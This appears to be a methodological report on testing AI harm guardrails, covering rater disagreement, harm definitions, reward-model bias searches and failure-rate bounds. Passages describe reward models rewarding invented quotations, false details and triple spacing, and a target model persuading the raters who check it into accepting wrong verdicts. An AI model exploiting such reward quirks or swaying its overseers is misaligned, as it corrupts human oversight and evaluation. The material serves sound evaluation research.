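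New participants confirmed several patterns that the method had suggested. For example, when people had to choose between saving a human and saving a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other humans.

Smoothing can also remove real exceptions, which is a problem for harm searches. If most scenarios about routine doses of a drug are harmless, a predictor may also rate a scenario as harmless when it describes a fatal overdose in nearly the same words. The Moral Machine combined a fixed set of 20 characters in millions of ways, so the network had many similar dilemmas to learn from, but harm scenarios are far more varied. A search also selects cases in which the predictor overestimates harm, so its errors become related to the gap. Testers can use smoothed ratings to decide which scenarios to check next, but they still need a panel to confirm a case.

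### What the model should answer on contested cases

Some newer benchmarks give contested cases their own label. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 37,660 chatbot answers to Chinese prompts as safe, unsafe or disputed. An answer is disputed if it is ambiguous or if annotators cannot reach a stable decision. Requests to translate or reformat harmful material can produce disputed answers. Under the team's policy, a faithful translation of such material is unsafe, but one within clear criticism or risk analysis can be safe, and the line between them is sometimes unclear.

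Several language models produced the initial labels, and three safety experts then checked some of them without seeing the models' decisions. The "disputed" label therefore records uncertainty about how to apply one company's policy, not how much a population disagrees.

A separate label does not determine what the target model should have answered. One position is that it should match the majority of a stated population, because a guardrail must either block or allow an action. If 60% of people call an action harmful, a guardrail that always blocks it matches a random person's judgment 60% of the time. A guardrail that imitates the split by blocking at random 60% of the time matches only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues also argue that a model can reproduce the spread of judgments perfectly and still lead to decisions that many people reject.

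The main objection to majority rule among raters is that it can override the people most at risk. *Jury Learning*, by Gordon and colleagues, therefore proposes that developers decide openly whose judgment counts. Even then, a majority of the selected jury can outvote the other members.

The other position is that the model should reproduce the spread of judgments, returning 0.4 if 40% of people would call an action harmful. This preserves information that a majority label discards. A developer can then decide that objections from 30% of people are enough to block an action, or send divided cases to a human reviewer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which retaining disagreement improved models' performance and calibration and revealed minority views. However, a score of 0.4 does not show who objects or why, and some of the objections may be careless answers.

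An average can also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose half of the raters choose 1 on a five-point harm scale and half choose 5, while the model predicts that everyone will choose 3. The averages match, but the model is two points off for every rater. Elle's measure for ordered answers, which compares whole distributions, would score this model 0.5 out of 1.

Whether a verdict counts as an error can depend on whether it is compared with the majority's judgment or with the share of people who call the action harmful. For example, if 55% of people call an action harmful and the guardrail's threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.45 is a false clearance by majority rule, even though it is only 0.10 below the share. If the model returns 0.99 instead, it agrees with the majority but overstates the share by 0.44.

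Neither position fully suits a guardrail that estimates the probability of an event. In the care robot example, if the text omits whether the door opens in a fire, a good model should be uncertain about injury too. If the raters disagree about whether confinement is itself a harm, better forecasting cannot settle the question, and people have to decide it when they define the harmful event $H$. Testers can count only confirmed cases as errors and report the contested ones with their rating distributions. The guardrail's designers still have to choose how to handle contested cases, because the guardrail will either block or allow the robot's action.

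## Finding out why the verdicts differ and who is right

A confirmed case shows that the target model and fresh raters give different verdicts, but it doesn't show what to repair. The model may have failed to predict a consequence, it may not count that consequence as harm, or it may have made different assumptions from the raters about details the scenario leaves out. The raters can also be wrong, in which case the model may need no repair.

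### Forecast, meaning and assumed facts

The verdict on action $a$ in scenario $s$ combines two judgments about each possible outcome $o$:

$$V(s,a) = \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\; c(o).$$

The first factor is the forecast, the probability that the outcome will occur. The second, $c(o)$, is the probability that the outcome counts as harm.

Suppose a user tells her AI calendar assistant to clear her Saturday, and it is about to cancel lunch with her grandmother, who turns 80 that day. The only outcome that matters here is the grandmother spending her birthday alone. Raters put the chance of this at 0.6 on average, and 90% of them count it as harm.

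| | Chance that she is alone | Chance that this counts as harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The two models give almost the same verdict for different reasons. Model A predicts that the grandmother will have company. Model B predicts that she will be alone but classifies little besides injury and financial loss as harm. Better knowledge of family life might correct model A, but it wouldn't correct model B, which needs a broader definition of harm.

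Forecasts can also differ because the scenario omits a fact. For example, the raters and model A might both put the chance that the grandmother will be alone at 80% if no other relative has planned a visit, and at zero if one has. If the raters put the chance that nobody has planned a visit at 75%, their forecast is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. If model A puts it at 6.25%, its forecast is 0.05. To test this explanation, the tester can add a sentence stating that nobody else plans to visit. If both forecasts then rise to 0.8, they differed only because the two sides had assumed different facts. If model A's forecast stays at 0.05, the two sides disagree about what will happen even when given the same fact.

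Some safety scores keep such parts separate. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) adds up an action's effects on each group of people, weighted by their likelihood, extent and immediacy. Fitting the weights to 500 labeled prompts gave unlikely effects almost no weight. A guardrail with these weights could predict a small risk of disaster and barely count it in the score, but a tester could find the reason by looking at the weights.

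A single total doesn't show the reasons behind a score. *SciHazard* (2026) scores chatbot answers to dangerous scientific questions. Unless the chatbot refuses, the score is the question's severity, from 1 to 5, times the sum of two ratings, divided by 8. The ratings, each from 1 to 4, measure how usable the answer is and how much dangerous knowledge it adds. An answer rated 2 and 2 on a question of severity 5 scores 2.5, and so does an answer rated 2 and 3 on a question of severity 4.

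### Asking the two questions separately

To find out which part differs, the tester asks the target model and the raters two questions in separate sessions: how likely the grandmother is to spend the day alone, and whether it would be a harm if she did. The tester then gives the model the raters' forecast ("assume a 60% chance that she will be alone") and asks for a new verdict. Model A's verdict changes to $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, which closes the gap. Model B's stays at 0.03, because its own forecast was already 60%.

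Often the model and the raters differ on both parts. For example, if the model has a forecast of 0.2 and a meaning of 0.3, while the raters have 0.6 and 0.9, the model's verdict is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ and the raters' is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, a gap of 0.48. Replacing just one of the model's values with the raters' raises its verdict to 0.18, whichever value is replaced, and closes only a quarter of the gap. Half of the gap, $(0.6 - 0.2)(0.9 - 0.3) = 0.24$, closes only when both values are replaced. A tester who tries one correction and sees little improvement might wrongly conclude that the model was already right about that part.

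The tester should also check whether the product of the model's two answers matches its original verdict. Suppose it answers 0.6 and 0.9 when asked separately, which gives 0.54, but returned 0.03 as a guardrail. It may not have taken the birthday into account until the question mentioned it. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models on requests whose danger lay in a hidden hazard in an accompanying image. Gemini 3 Pro completely missed the hazard in 29.7% of cases. Adding a written safety policy for the relevant type of danger typically cut failure rates by at least 20%, and Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model, then failed in only 2.9% of cases. A question that names the outcome could give a similar hint, so a good answer to it doesn't show that the guardrail would have identified the outcome unprompted.

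Another possibility is that the model reacted to the wording. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) distinguishes how risky a request sounds from how risky its consequences would be. When the two conflict, a model may refuse a harmless request that sounds alarming or accept a dangerous one that sounds innocent. A tester can reword the scenario in calmer or more alarming language, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

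Raters' answers can also fail the multiplication check. In the earlier example of the clinic's backup, the raters objected to taking the risk at all, so correcting the model's forecast, or its view of how bad missed chemotherapy would be, would not resolve the disagreement.

### Changing one feature at a time

Once the tester knows which part differs, small edits can show which feature of the scenario is responsible. A search for disagreements uses edits that should leave the harm unchanged. For diagnosis, the tester deliberately changes something that might matter and has new raters judge each version. With invented figures, the results for model B might be:

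| Change to the lunch scenario | Raters | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Consent: the grandmother had asked for a quiet day alone | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Severity: the user was also going to bring her insulin | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Person affected: a colleague the user hardly knows | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| What would have happened otherwise: the restaurant had already cancelled | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The raters respond to all four edits, while the model responds strongly only to the physical danger. The model's responses fit a definition of harm that leaves out loneliness. The results don't show whether the model ignores consent, because adding consent could barely lower a verdict of 0.03. Testing that would require adding consent to a scenario that the model already rates as harmful.

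*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared the effects of such edits on 22 language models and on people. Each scenario offered a choice between following and breaking a moral rule. One kind of edit spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described someone's suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. The edits made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and the stated benefit had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, closeness had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and the stated benefit (8.3).

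A model's agreement with people on the unedited scenarios was a poor guide to how it would respond to changes in closeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's preference on half of the unedited scenarios, but across scenarios its response to closeness was almost unrelated to theirs (a correlation of 0.09). With 20 scenarios, correlations like this are uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction. The participants also chose an action instead of judging harm. Still, a guardrail that agrees with raters about the grandmother's lunch could differ from them if the person affected is a stranger.

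Models can also miss an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, had people and models rate the morality of 30 actions before and after small rewordings. In one action, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the rewording changed "shame" to "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The model did respond to another edit, which changed copying a classmate's exam answers to copying notes about the exam. Its rating rose by 1.43 points and people's by 0.97. People also disagreed more about the shaving version than about the original, perhaps because some misread it, so even a one-letter edit needs its own panel of human raters.

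Testers have to check that an edit changes only what they intended. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers checked 100 moral dilemmas that a language model had edited. All 100 kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check, including those for unintended effects and natural-sounding text. If 6% of edits are faulty, a diagnosis that uses five edits has a 27% chance of including at least one faulty one.

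Single edits also miss features that matter only in combination. *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011) found that people's moral judgments depend on where a threat comes from, whether the harm was inevitable and how directly someone causes it, and that these factors interact. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) generates stories in which harm is a means or a side effect, avoidable or inevitable, and the result of acting or of failing to act. Crossing these three features gives eight versions of a story. A tester could use the same design to find out, for example, whether inevitability excuses harm as a side effect but not harm used as a means.

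### Definitions of harm and their baselines

The last edit in the lunch example changed what would have happened without the assistant. Many philosophers define harm by comparison with that alternative. On the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off overall than they would otherwise have been.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Let $U$ be how good a result is for the person affected and $\bar a$ a default action, such as giving no treatment. If action $a$ in context $x$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is

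$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The formula ranges over the outcomes $y^*$ that the default action might have had in the same case and counts only those that would have been better for the person.

In their main example, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a death rate of 20%. By the formula, Treatment 1 causes no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died untreated. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

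LawZero's guardrail also compares an action with a baseline, but it subtracts overall risks instead of comparing outcomes for each patient. If the harmful event $H$ is "the patient dies", the guardrail allows both treatments, because each lowers the probability of $H$ from 50% to 20%. Raters who object to a treatment that kills would disagree with the guardrail's verdict on treatment 2, even if they accepted every forecast. The designers could fix this by defining $H$ as "the treatment kills a patient who would have recovered without it". Bengio and colleagues also intend the Predictor to represent uncertainty about what a description of harm means, so that a plausible harmful reading raises the predicted risk. This helps only if the Predictor gives that reading enough weight, and model B in the lunch example does not.

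Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which baseline comparison and ordinary judgment clearly differ. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob loses his clubs either way, so by baseline comparison Alice did not harm him, although most people would presumably say that she did. A guardrail that measures how much Alice's theft adds to the probability that Bob loses his clubs would get zero and allow the theft. Immerman notes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem, known as preemption, has led some philosophers to give up the comparative account, or even the notion of harm, though he defends a version of the account himself.

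Richens and colleagues solve the problem by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's theft. They keep fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs. Bob would still have them, so Alice harmed him.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) treats similar cases in much the same way, but uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On its definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. In the paper's example, not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't. Raters from two countries could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the waiter was harmed.

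The two definitions conflict when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues say that the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default action, because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues respond that the rival definition also has counterintuitive results and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. They let whoever applies their formula choose the default, so a tester who chose no treatment as the default would find harm.

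Neither definition of harm can settle a dispute between raters and a model on its own. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues accept the intuition that Alice harms Bob only in the first case, and reproduce it by counting only direct effects in that case and all effects in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that being free to choose which effects count lets a modeler tailor the result. Their own definition requires choosing a default and the available alternatives, and they say reasonable people can disagree about these choices.

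The definitions still help a tester decide what to ask when diagnosing a disagreement. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and the injured driver says it should have alerted him instead. The manufacturer assumes the car had only two options, while the driver counts alerting him as a third. A tester can ask raters what else the agent could have done and what the person affected was entitled to expect. The tester can then state both in the scenario and check whether the raters and the model still disagree.

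### When the raters are wrong

Suppose a landlord's software is about to seal the air vents in a damp flat to save heat. Lay raters put the chance that a tenant will fall ill at 5%, because they are thinking of the next few days. A building engineer expects mold within months and puts the chance of illness at 40%. If 95% of people agree that such an illness would be a harm, the lay verdict is $0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$. A verdict of 0.36 from the target model then looks like a false alarm, although it is close to the $0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.38$ that follows from the engineer's forecast.

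The split between forecast and meaning suggests which question to give to whom. The engineer knows more about mold than the public but has no special authority on whether a tenant's illness is a harm. A tester can therefore combine the expert's forecast with the population's judgment of the outcome:

$$V_{\text{informed}} = \sum_o P_{\text{expert}}(o \mid s,a)\; c_{\text{people}}(o).$$

In the example this gives $0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.38$, almost the same as the model's verdict.

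Records of past cases can show who is right about some forecasts. Suppose tenants fell ill in 40 of 100 similar flats after someone sealed the vents. The tester can count illness as 1 and no illness as 0, then score each forecast by its average squared distance from the outcomes, with lower scores being better. A constant forecast of 0.05 scores 0.36, while one of 0.40 scores 0.24. This check requires outcomes that the forecasters have not seen and enough comparable cases, so it is least useful for rare disasters. It also cannot resolve a dispute about meaning, such as whether a lonely birthday is a harm, because records of outcomes don't settle that question.

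### Experts, added facts, discussion and AI assistance

Without such records, the tester has to improve the raters' judgment. One way is to ask experts, who know more but can also apply a different standard of harm. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, safety experts often disagreed with the majority of raters but gave only overall verdicts, so it is unclear how often they had foreseen consequences that others missed. It is safer to ask experts how likely each consequence is within a set period, such as a year, and to keep their view of what counts as harm separate.

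Giving ordinary raters the missing facts costs less, and the verdict still comes from the chosen population. Half of a new panel reads the original scenario, and the other half reads it with a note that sealed vents can cause mold within months. The difference between the two halves' verdicts measures the note's effect. But the way the facts are presented can also influence raters. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, vivid descriptions of suffering changed people's choices, although the team had designed the edits to leave the outcomes unchanged. A note should therefore give the risk in plain figures and include facts that favor the action, such as the cost of heating the flat.

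Discussion can bring out a fact that only one rater knows. In an experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators withdrew some of their own labels after reading one another's reasons, though some annotators may only have given in to the others. If 20 people discuss a case in four groups of five, their final answers are no longer 20 independent judgments. It is easier to tell learning from conformity if raters answer privately before and after the discussion and give a reason for any change.

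An AI assistant could explain a delayed effect to thousands of raters at little cost, but the raters might accept a good explanation of a wrong forecast. Schröder and colleagues summarize several studies of how people rate models' moral reasoning. Dillion and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. Aharoni and colleagues found that people considered GPT-4's moral evaluations more rational and trustworthy than other people's. These studies measured how convincing the models were, not whether they were right, and newer models may be even more convincing.

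The danger is greatest when the target model explains its verdict to the raters checking it. Suppose the raters accept its explanation 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and it is right in 30% of the disputed cases. The raters then give the right answer $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ of the time, which is worse than guessing. They would also agree with the model much more often than before, so the tester might conclude that most of the confirmed cases had been the raters' mistakes.

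A tester can measure this effect on cases with known outcomes by having the assistant argue for the correct verdict to some raters and for the wrong one to others. If both arguments persuade 80% of their readers, the raters are following the assistant without telling good arguments from bad ones. If the wrong argument persuades only 60%, the raters in the example would be right $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time, barely better than chance. An assistant that supplies checkable facts without recommending a verdict gives raters less to defer to, though its choice of facts can still mislead them.

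## From confirmed cases to general patterns and failure rates

Suppose a search has produced 40 confirmed false clearances. Developers need to know what these cases have in common before they can repair the target model. They also need to know how often such cases occur before they can decide whether to use the model at all. Diagnosing a single case can suggest a pattern, such as the model missing harms that appear only months later, but someone has to test it on new scenarios before relying on it.

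### A search for patterns in a reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for general patterns instead of collecting single cases. They look for features of chatbot answers that a reward model prefers but people would not. The study tests preference scores, not harm verdicts, and uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of human judges. It therefore provides no evidence about guardrails, but testers could use a similar procedure on them.

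A feature is anything a short description can capture, such as ending an answer with "Hope this helps!". To measure its effect, the team takes an answer to a prompt $x$ and has another language model add the feature while changing as little else as possible. This gives a pair of answers, $y_1$ with the feature and $y_0$ without it. For a feature $A$, the team then computes two averages over many prompts:

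$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big], \qquad J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_1 .$$

$R(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, and a tie counts as half a preference. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning it raises the reward but makes the answer worse in the judge's view. Pairs are necessary because answers that happen to share a feature usually share others too. For example, long answers may also be more detailed.

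The search for candidate features starts with 20 topics, such as made-up events or requests for how-to guides, and a language model writes user prompts for each. The topics are separate because a reward model can score a feature highly in only one context. In a preliminary test, the reward model gave higher scores to lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Six open-weight chatbots answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads the scored answers and proposes features more common among the high-scoring ones. Its instructions omit the goal of finding biases, because it might otherwise propose only biases already described in its training data.

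Wang and colleagues refine up to 64 candidates per topic over five rounds. In each round, they test the candidates on 16 or 32 prompts and discard many of those that do worst on either criterion. They favor candidates that no other candidate beats on both criteria, and a language model writes four variations of each survivor for the next round. They also tried testing the same total of 320 candidates in three rounds and in one. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, but they ran each version only once.

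At most ten candidates per topic reach validation on new prompts. Three models from different companies now make the edits, because a single model might always introduce another change along with the feature. A candidate must pass a significance test on both criteria after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. Without the correction, ten candidates with no real effect would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 on a given test, if the tests were independent. The team then manually removed duplicates and features that people would not clearly dislike.

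This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The final test used another unseen set of prompts and required an effect to hold for at least two of the three rewriters. The team doubled the middle of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17 and compared the result with 0.01. With p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3, for example, the result is 0.0068, so the candidate passes even though the effect was not significant for one rewriter.

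Ten of the 17 candidates held for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had all passed validation. Some may be real effects too weak for the stricter threshold, but others may have passed validation by chance.

If a rewriter raises an answer's score by adding a feature, removing that feature should lower the score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They then check each explanation by adding the proposed feature to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the proposed features changed the score as expected in both directions, depending on the models, so a plausible explanation of a score is often wrong or incomplete.

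### Triple spaces and invented quotations

Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a public benchmark at the time. They found that it often scores an answer higher when three spaces separate the words instead of one. Their search reached this feature in four steps, starting from a typo in one of the sampled answers.

| Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers the answer with it |
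|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features that raised it would have dropped them and never reached the spacing. They probably survived because the judge rated them so poorly. The figures come from small batches of prompts, and the effect varied by topic, appearing for most but not all kinds of conversational request that call for plain text.

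The search also found that, on questions about made-up events, the reward model favored answers that included a short quotation attributed to a named official or agency, with no source. In one pair, the original answer says that the chatbot can't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The rewritten version adds that an invented editor-in-chief said, "That's false."

Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader pattern, so they hand-wrote a more general feature describing answers that include specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of 0.51, but the judge preferred the answers with false details in only 15.6% of pairs. A search may therefore describe a real pattern too narrowly, and testers should try broader versions of the features it returns.

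Not every candidate was as clearly bad as these. One of the 17 was a suggestion that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. The judge tended to prefer answers without it. The suggestion may seem condescending in one example, where a user asks for confirmation that the rapper Tupac is alive. But other readers might find it kind, and a single model judge can't show that people disagree.

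### Planting known faults

The search found nothing in 13 topics. Either the reward model has no strong biases there or the search missed them. A tester can find out how much a search misses by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds.

Wang and colleagues did this for the first step of their search, in which a language model proposes features. They altered a reward model to add a fixed bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature. The three planted features were opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. Random noise in the scores imitated the effect of everything else in an answer.

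The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The recovery rate is good, but it suggests that the model proposes some features because they are familiar or easy to notice, whatever the scores. That tendency would not help it find an unfamiliar fault. Recovery was worse when very few or nearly all of the sampled answers had the feature. If no answer has it, the model has no example to learn from, and the search can find the feature only through later variations, as it did with the triple spaces.

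Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably didn't miss any obvious and pervasive bias. The evidence is limited, because each condition had only ten trials and all three features were simple enough for a text-matching rule to detect. The test also didn't cover the later rounds or the validation, so it doesn't measure the recovery rate of the whole search.

### The same search for harm verdicts

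To adapt the procedure, a tester looks for features of scenarios instead of answers. Take scenarios that raters call harmful, and suppose the candidate feature is "an official has approved the action". A rewriter produces a version $s_1$ with the approval and a version $s_0$ without it. The tester then compares how much the feature changes the raters' judgment with how much it changes the target model's verdict:

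$$D(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(s_1) - h(s_0)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q(s_1) - q(s_0)\big].$$

If approval lowers the share of raters who answer "harmful" from 0.85 to 0.82 and lowers the model's verdict from 0.70 to 0.15, then $D = -0.03 + 0.55 = 0.52$, and the pattern leads to false clearances. A strongly negative $D$ indicates a pattern that can lead to false alarms. Wang and colleagues' judge had to prefer the answers without the feature, but raters don't have to move in the opposite direction from the target. Approval might make some actions less harmful, and a model that lowers its verdict by the same amount as the raters has made no mistake.

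A stand-in judge can guide the refinement, as Claude did for the reward model, and human raters can take over for validation and the final test. Different people should judge the two versions in each pair, so that nobody notices the edit and guesses its purpose. With ten candidates, 30 pairs per candidate and five raters per version, the final test needs 3,000 ratings, which take 50 hours at one minute each.

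That budget gives only moderate precision. If 80% of people would call each scenario harmful, chance differences between panels alone leave a margin of error of about 0.09 on the average change in human judgment. The tester could show that a feature doesn't lower the share of raters who call a scenario harmful by more than about 0.1, but could miss a smaller drop. A gap as large as 0.52 would still be clear.

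A tester can also easily plant faults in a harm verdict. For example, a few lines of code around the target model can subtract 2 from the log-odds of its verdict whenever a scenario mentions a weekend, so that a verdict of 0.60 becomes 0.17. Someone who doesn't know about the weekend rule then runs the search. Wang and colleagues' results suggest planting both common and rare features, including some that a language model would be unlikely to guess.

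If the search recovers 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimated recovery rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. This estimate applies to faults like the planted ones. Real faults may be harder to find, because testers can plant only the faults they can think of.

### From patterns to failure rates

Once a pattern is confirmed, the next step is to find out how often it causes harm in use. The search's success rate doesn't measure this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that optimization can find behaviors too rare to occur in practice and can miss others.

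If each scenario belongs to exactly one pattern $k$, the overall failure rate is

$$r = \sum_k w_k f_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the pattern's share of real use and $f_k$ is the share of scenarios within it on which the target fails. A pattern that fails 30% of the time but makes up 0.01% of use contributes 3 failures per 100,000 uses.

Suppose testers follow up a search with 1,000 scenarios, drawn at random within each of these groups:

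| Group | Tests | Failures | Share of use | Failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official has approved the action | 500 | 150 (30%) | 0.01% | 3 |
| The harm falls on someone the text doesn't name | 300 | 12 (4%) | 0.5% | 20 |
| Everything else | 200 | 0 | 99.49% | Unknown |

The target failed on 16.2% of the tests, but the two known patterns cause only about 23 failures per 100,000 uses. The second pattern causes most of these, although it looks much less serious in the tests. Fixing only the first pattern, which produced the most test failures, would prevent only 3 of the 23.

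Testers must estimate each pattern's failure rate $f_k$ from new scenarios drawn at random within that pattern. Nearly all the cases the search kept are failures, so reusing them would make $f_k$ far too high.

Testers can also reweight single scenarios instead of groups. If a generator writes scenario $s$ with probability $g(s)$ and it occurs in use with probability $p(s)$, then

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim g}\left[\frac{p(s)}{g(s)}\, F(s)\right],$$

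where $F(s)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling, the standard method for estimating rare events. A failure on a scenario that is 1,000 times as common in the search as in use counts as one thousandth of a failure. If the generator rarely writes a scenario that is common in use, however, a single failure on it can dominate the estimate. And if the generator never writes it, no weight can make up for the omission.

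Angell and colleagues, cited in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), sample from unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the normal version would produce rare harmful output. They know the probability of a text under both versions. People testing a guardrail don't know how likely a user is to bring it a particular scenario, so they usually have to work with groups of scenarios.

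Estimating a group's share of use is also difficult when the group is small. Suppose a classifier recognizes every approved action in the usage logs but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. If the approved actions make up 0.01% of use, they would appear to make up about 0.11%, eleven times their true share. People need to check a sample of the flagged records before anyone uses the share in a calculation.

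### Bounds when no failure appears

The last row of the table matters most for the total. With no failures in $n$ independent tests, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models, runs from zero to

$$\bar p = 1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), 200 tests give an upper limit of 1.8%. "Everything else" could therefore cause up to about 1,800 failures per 100,000 uses, nearly eighty times as many as the two known patterns together. To lower this limit to 23 per 100,000, testers would need about 16,000 random scenarios without a failure.

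The lower end of the interval stays at zero until a failure appears. Nazeri and colleagues raise it by searching for harmful answers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance of that exact answer. The chances of different harmful answers add up to no more than the total chance of a harmful answer, so their sum is a valid lower bound however the search found them. The search follows branches that are both fairly probable and similar to harmful answers in the model's internal activations.

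In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named one of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in 1,000 generated tokens, so the interval for the rate of harmful answers ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same number of tokens, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The upper and lower limits still differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and they apply to one fixed prompt, not to general use.

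The same reasoning applies to patterns of false clearances. Apart from sampling error, the failures from all confirmed patterns add up to a lower bound on the overall failure rate. In the example, this bound was 23 per 100,000. Further searching can raise it but can't reduce the upper limit of 1,800 per 100,000, because finding more failures isn't evidence that the rest of the model's use is safe.

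An interval also depends on how the tester draws the scenarios. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* computes Clopper–Pearson intervals for chatbots' failure rates over randomly generated conversations, some of which steer toward a harmful request. For one way of drawing conversations about cybercrime, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 was over 70%. The model could fail this often under attack and still fail very rarely with ordinary users.

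### Forecasting failures that have not occurred

Testers can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in their sample if they make an additional assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a chatbot's answer shows the unwanted behavior, since the chatbot answers the same query differently each time. Queries that look harmless in a single test often have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and a few have a much larger one than the rest.

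Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. In the study, $-\ln Q(n)$ fell roughly as a power of $n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in $n$, the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

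The method fits this curve to the ten highest values in the test set. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The experiments covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, and they assumed that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. Scenarios selected by a search break that assumption, so the forecast needs a separate random sample.

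For a guardrail whose verdict varies from run to run, the elicitation probability would be the chance that its verdict on a harmful scenario falls below the threshold. If the verdict never varies, this chance is always 0 or 1, so there is no curve to extend. Testers might instead use the verdict's distance from the threshold, but they would first have to check that it follows a similarly regular curve.

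### What an empty search shows

A search may find no failures because the target has few, because the generator never produces cases that expose them, or because the stand-in for human judgment makes the same mistakes as the target. In one experiment, a search found almost no failures in a model deliberately built with a fault.

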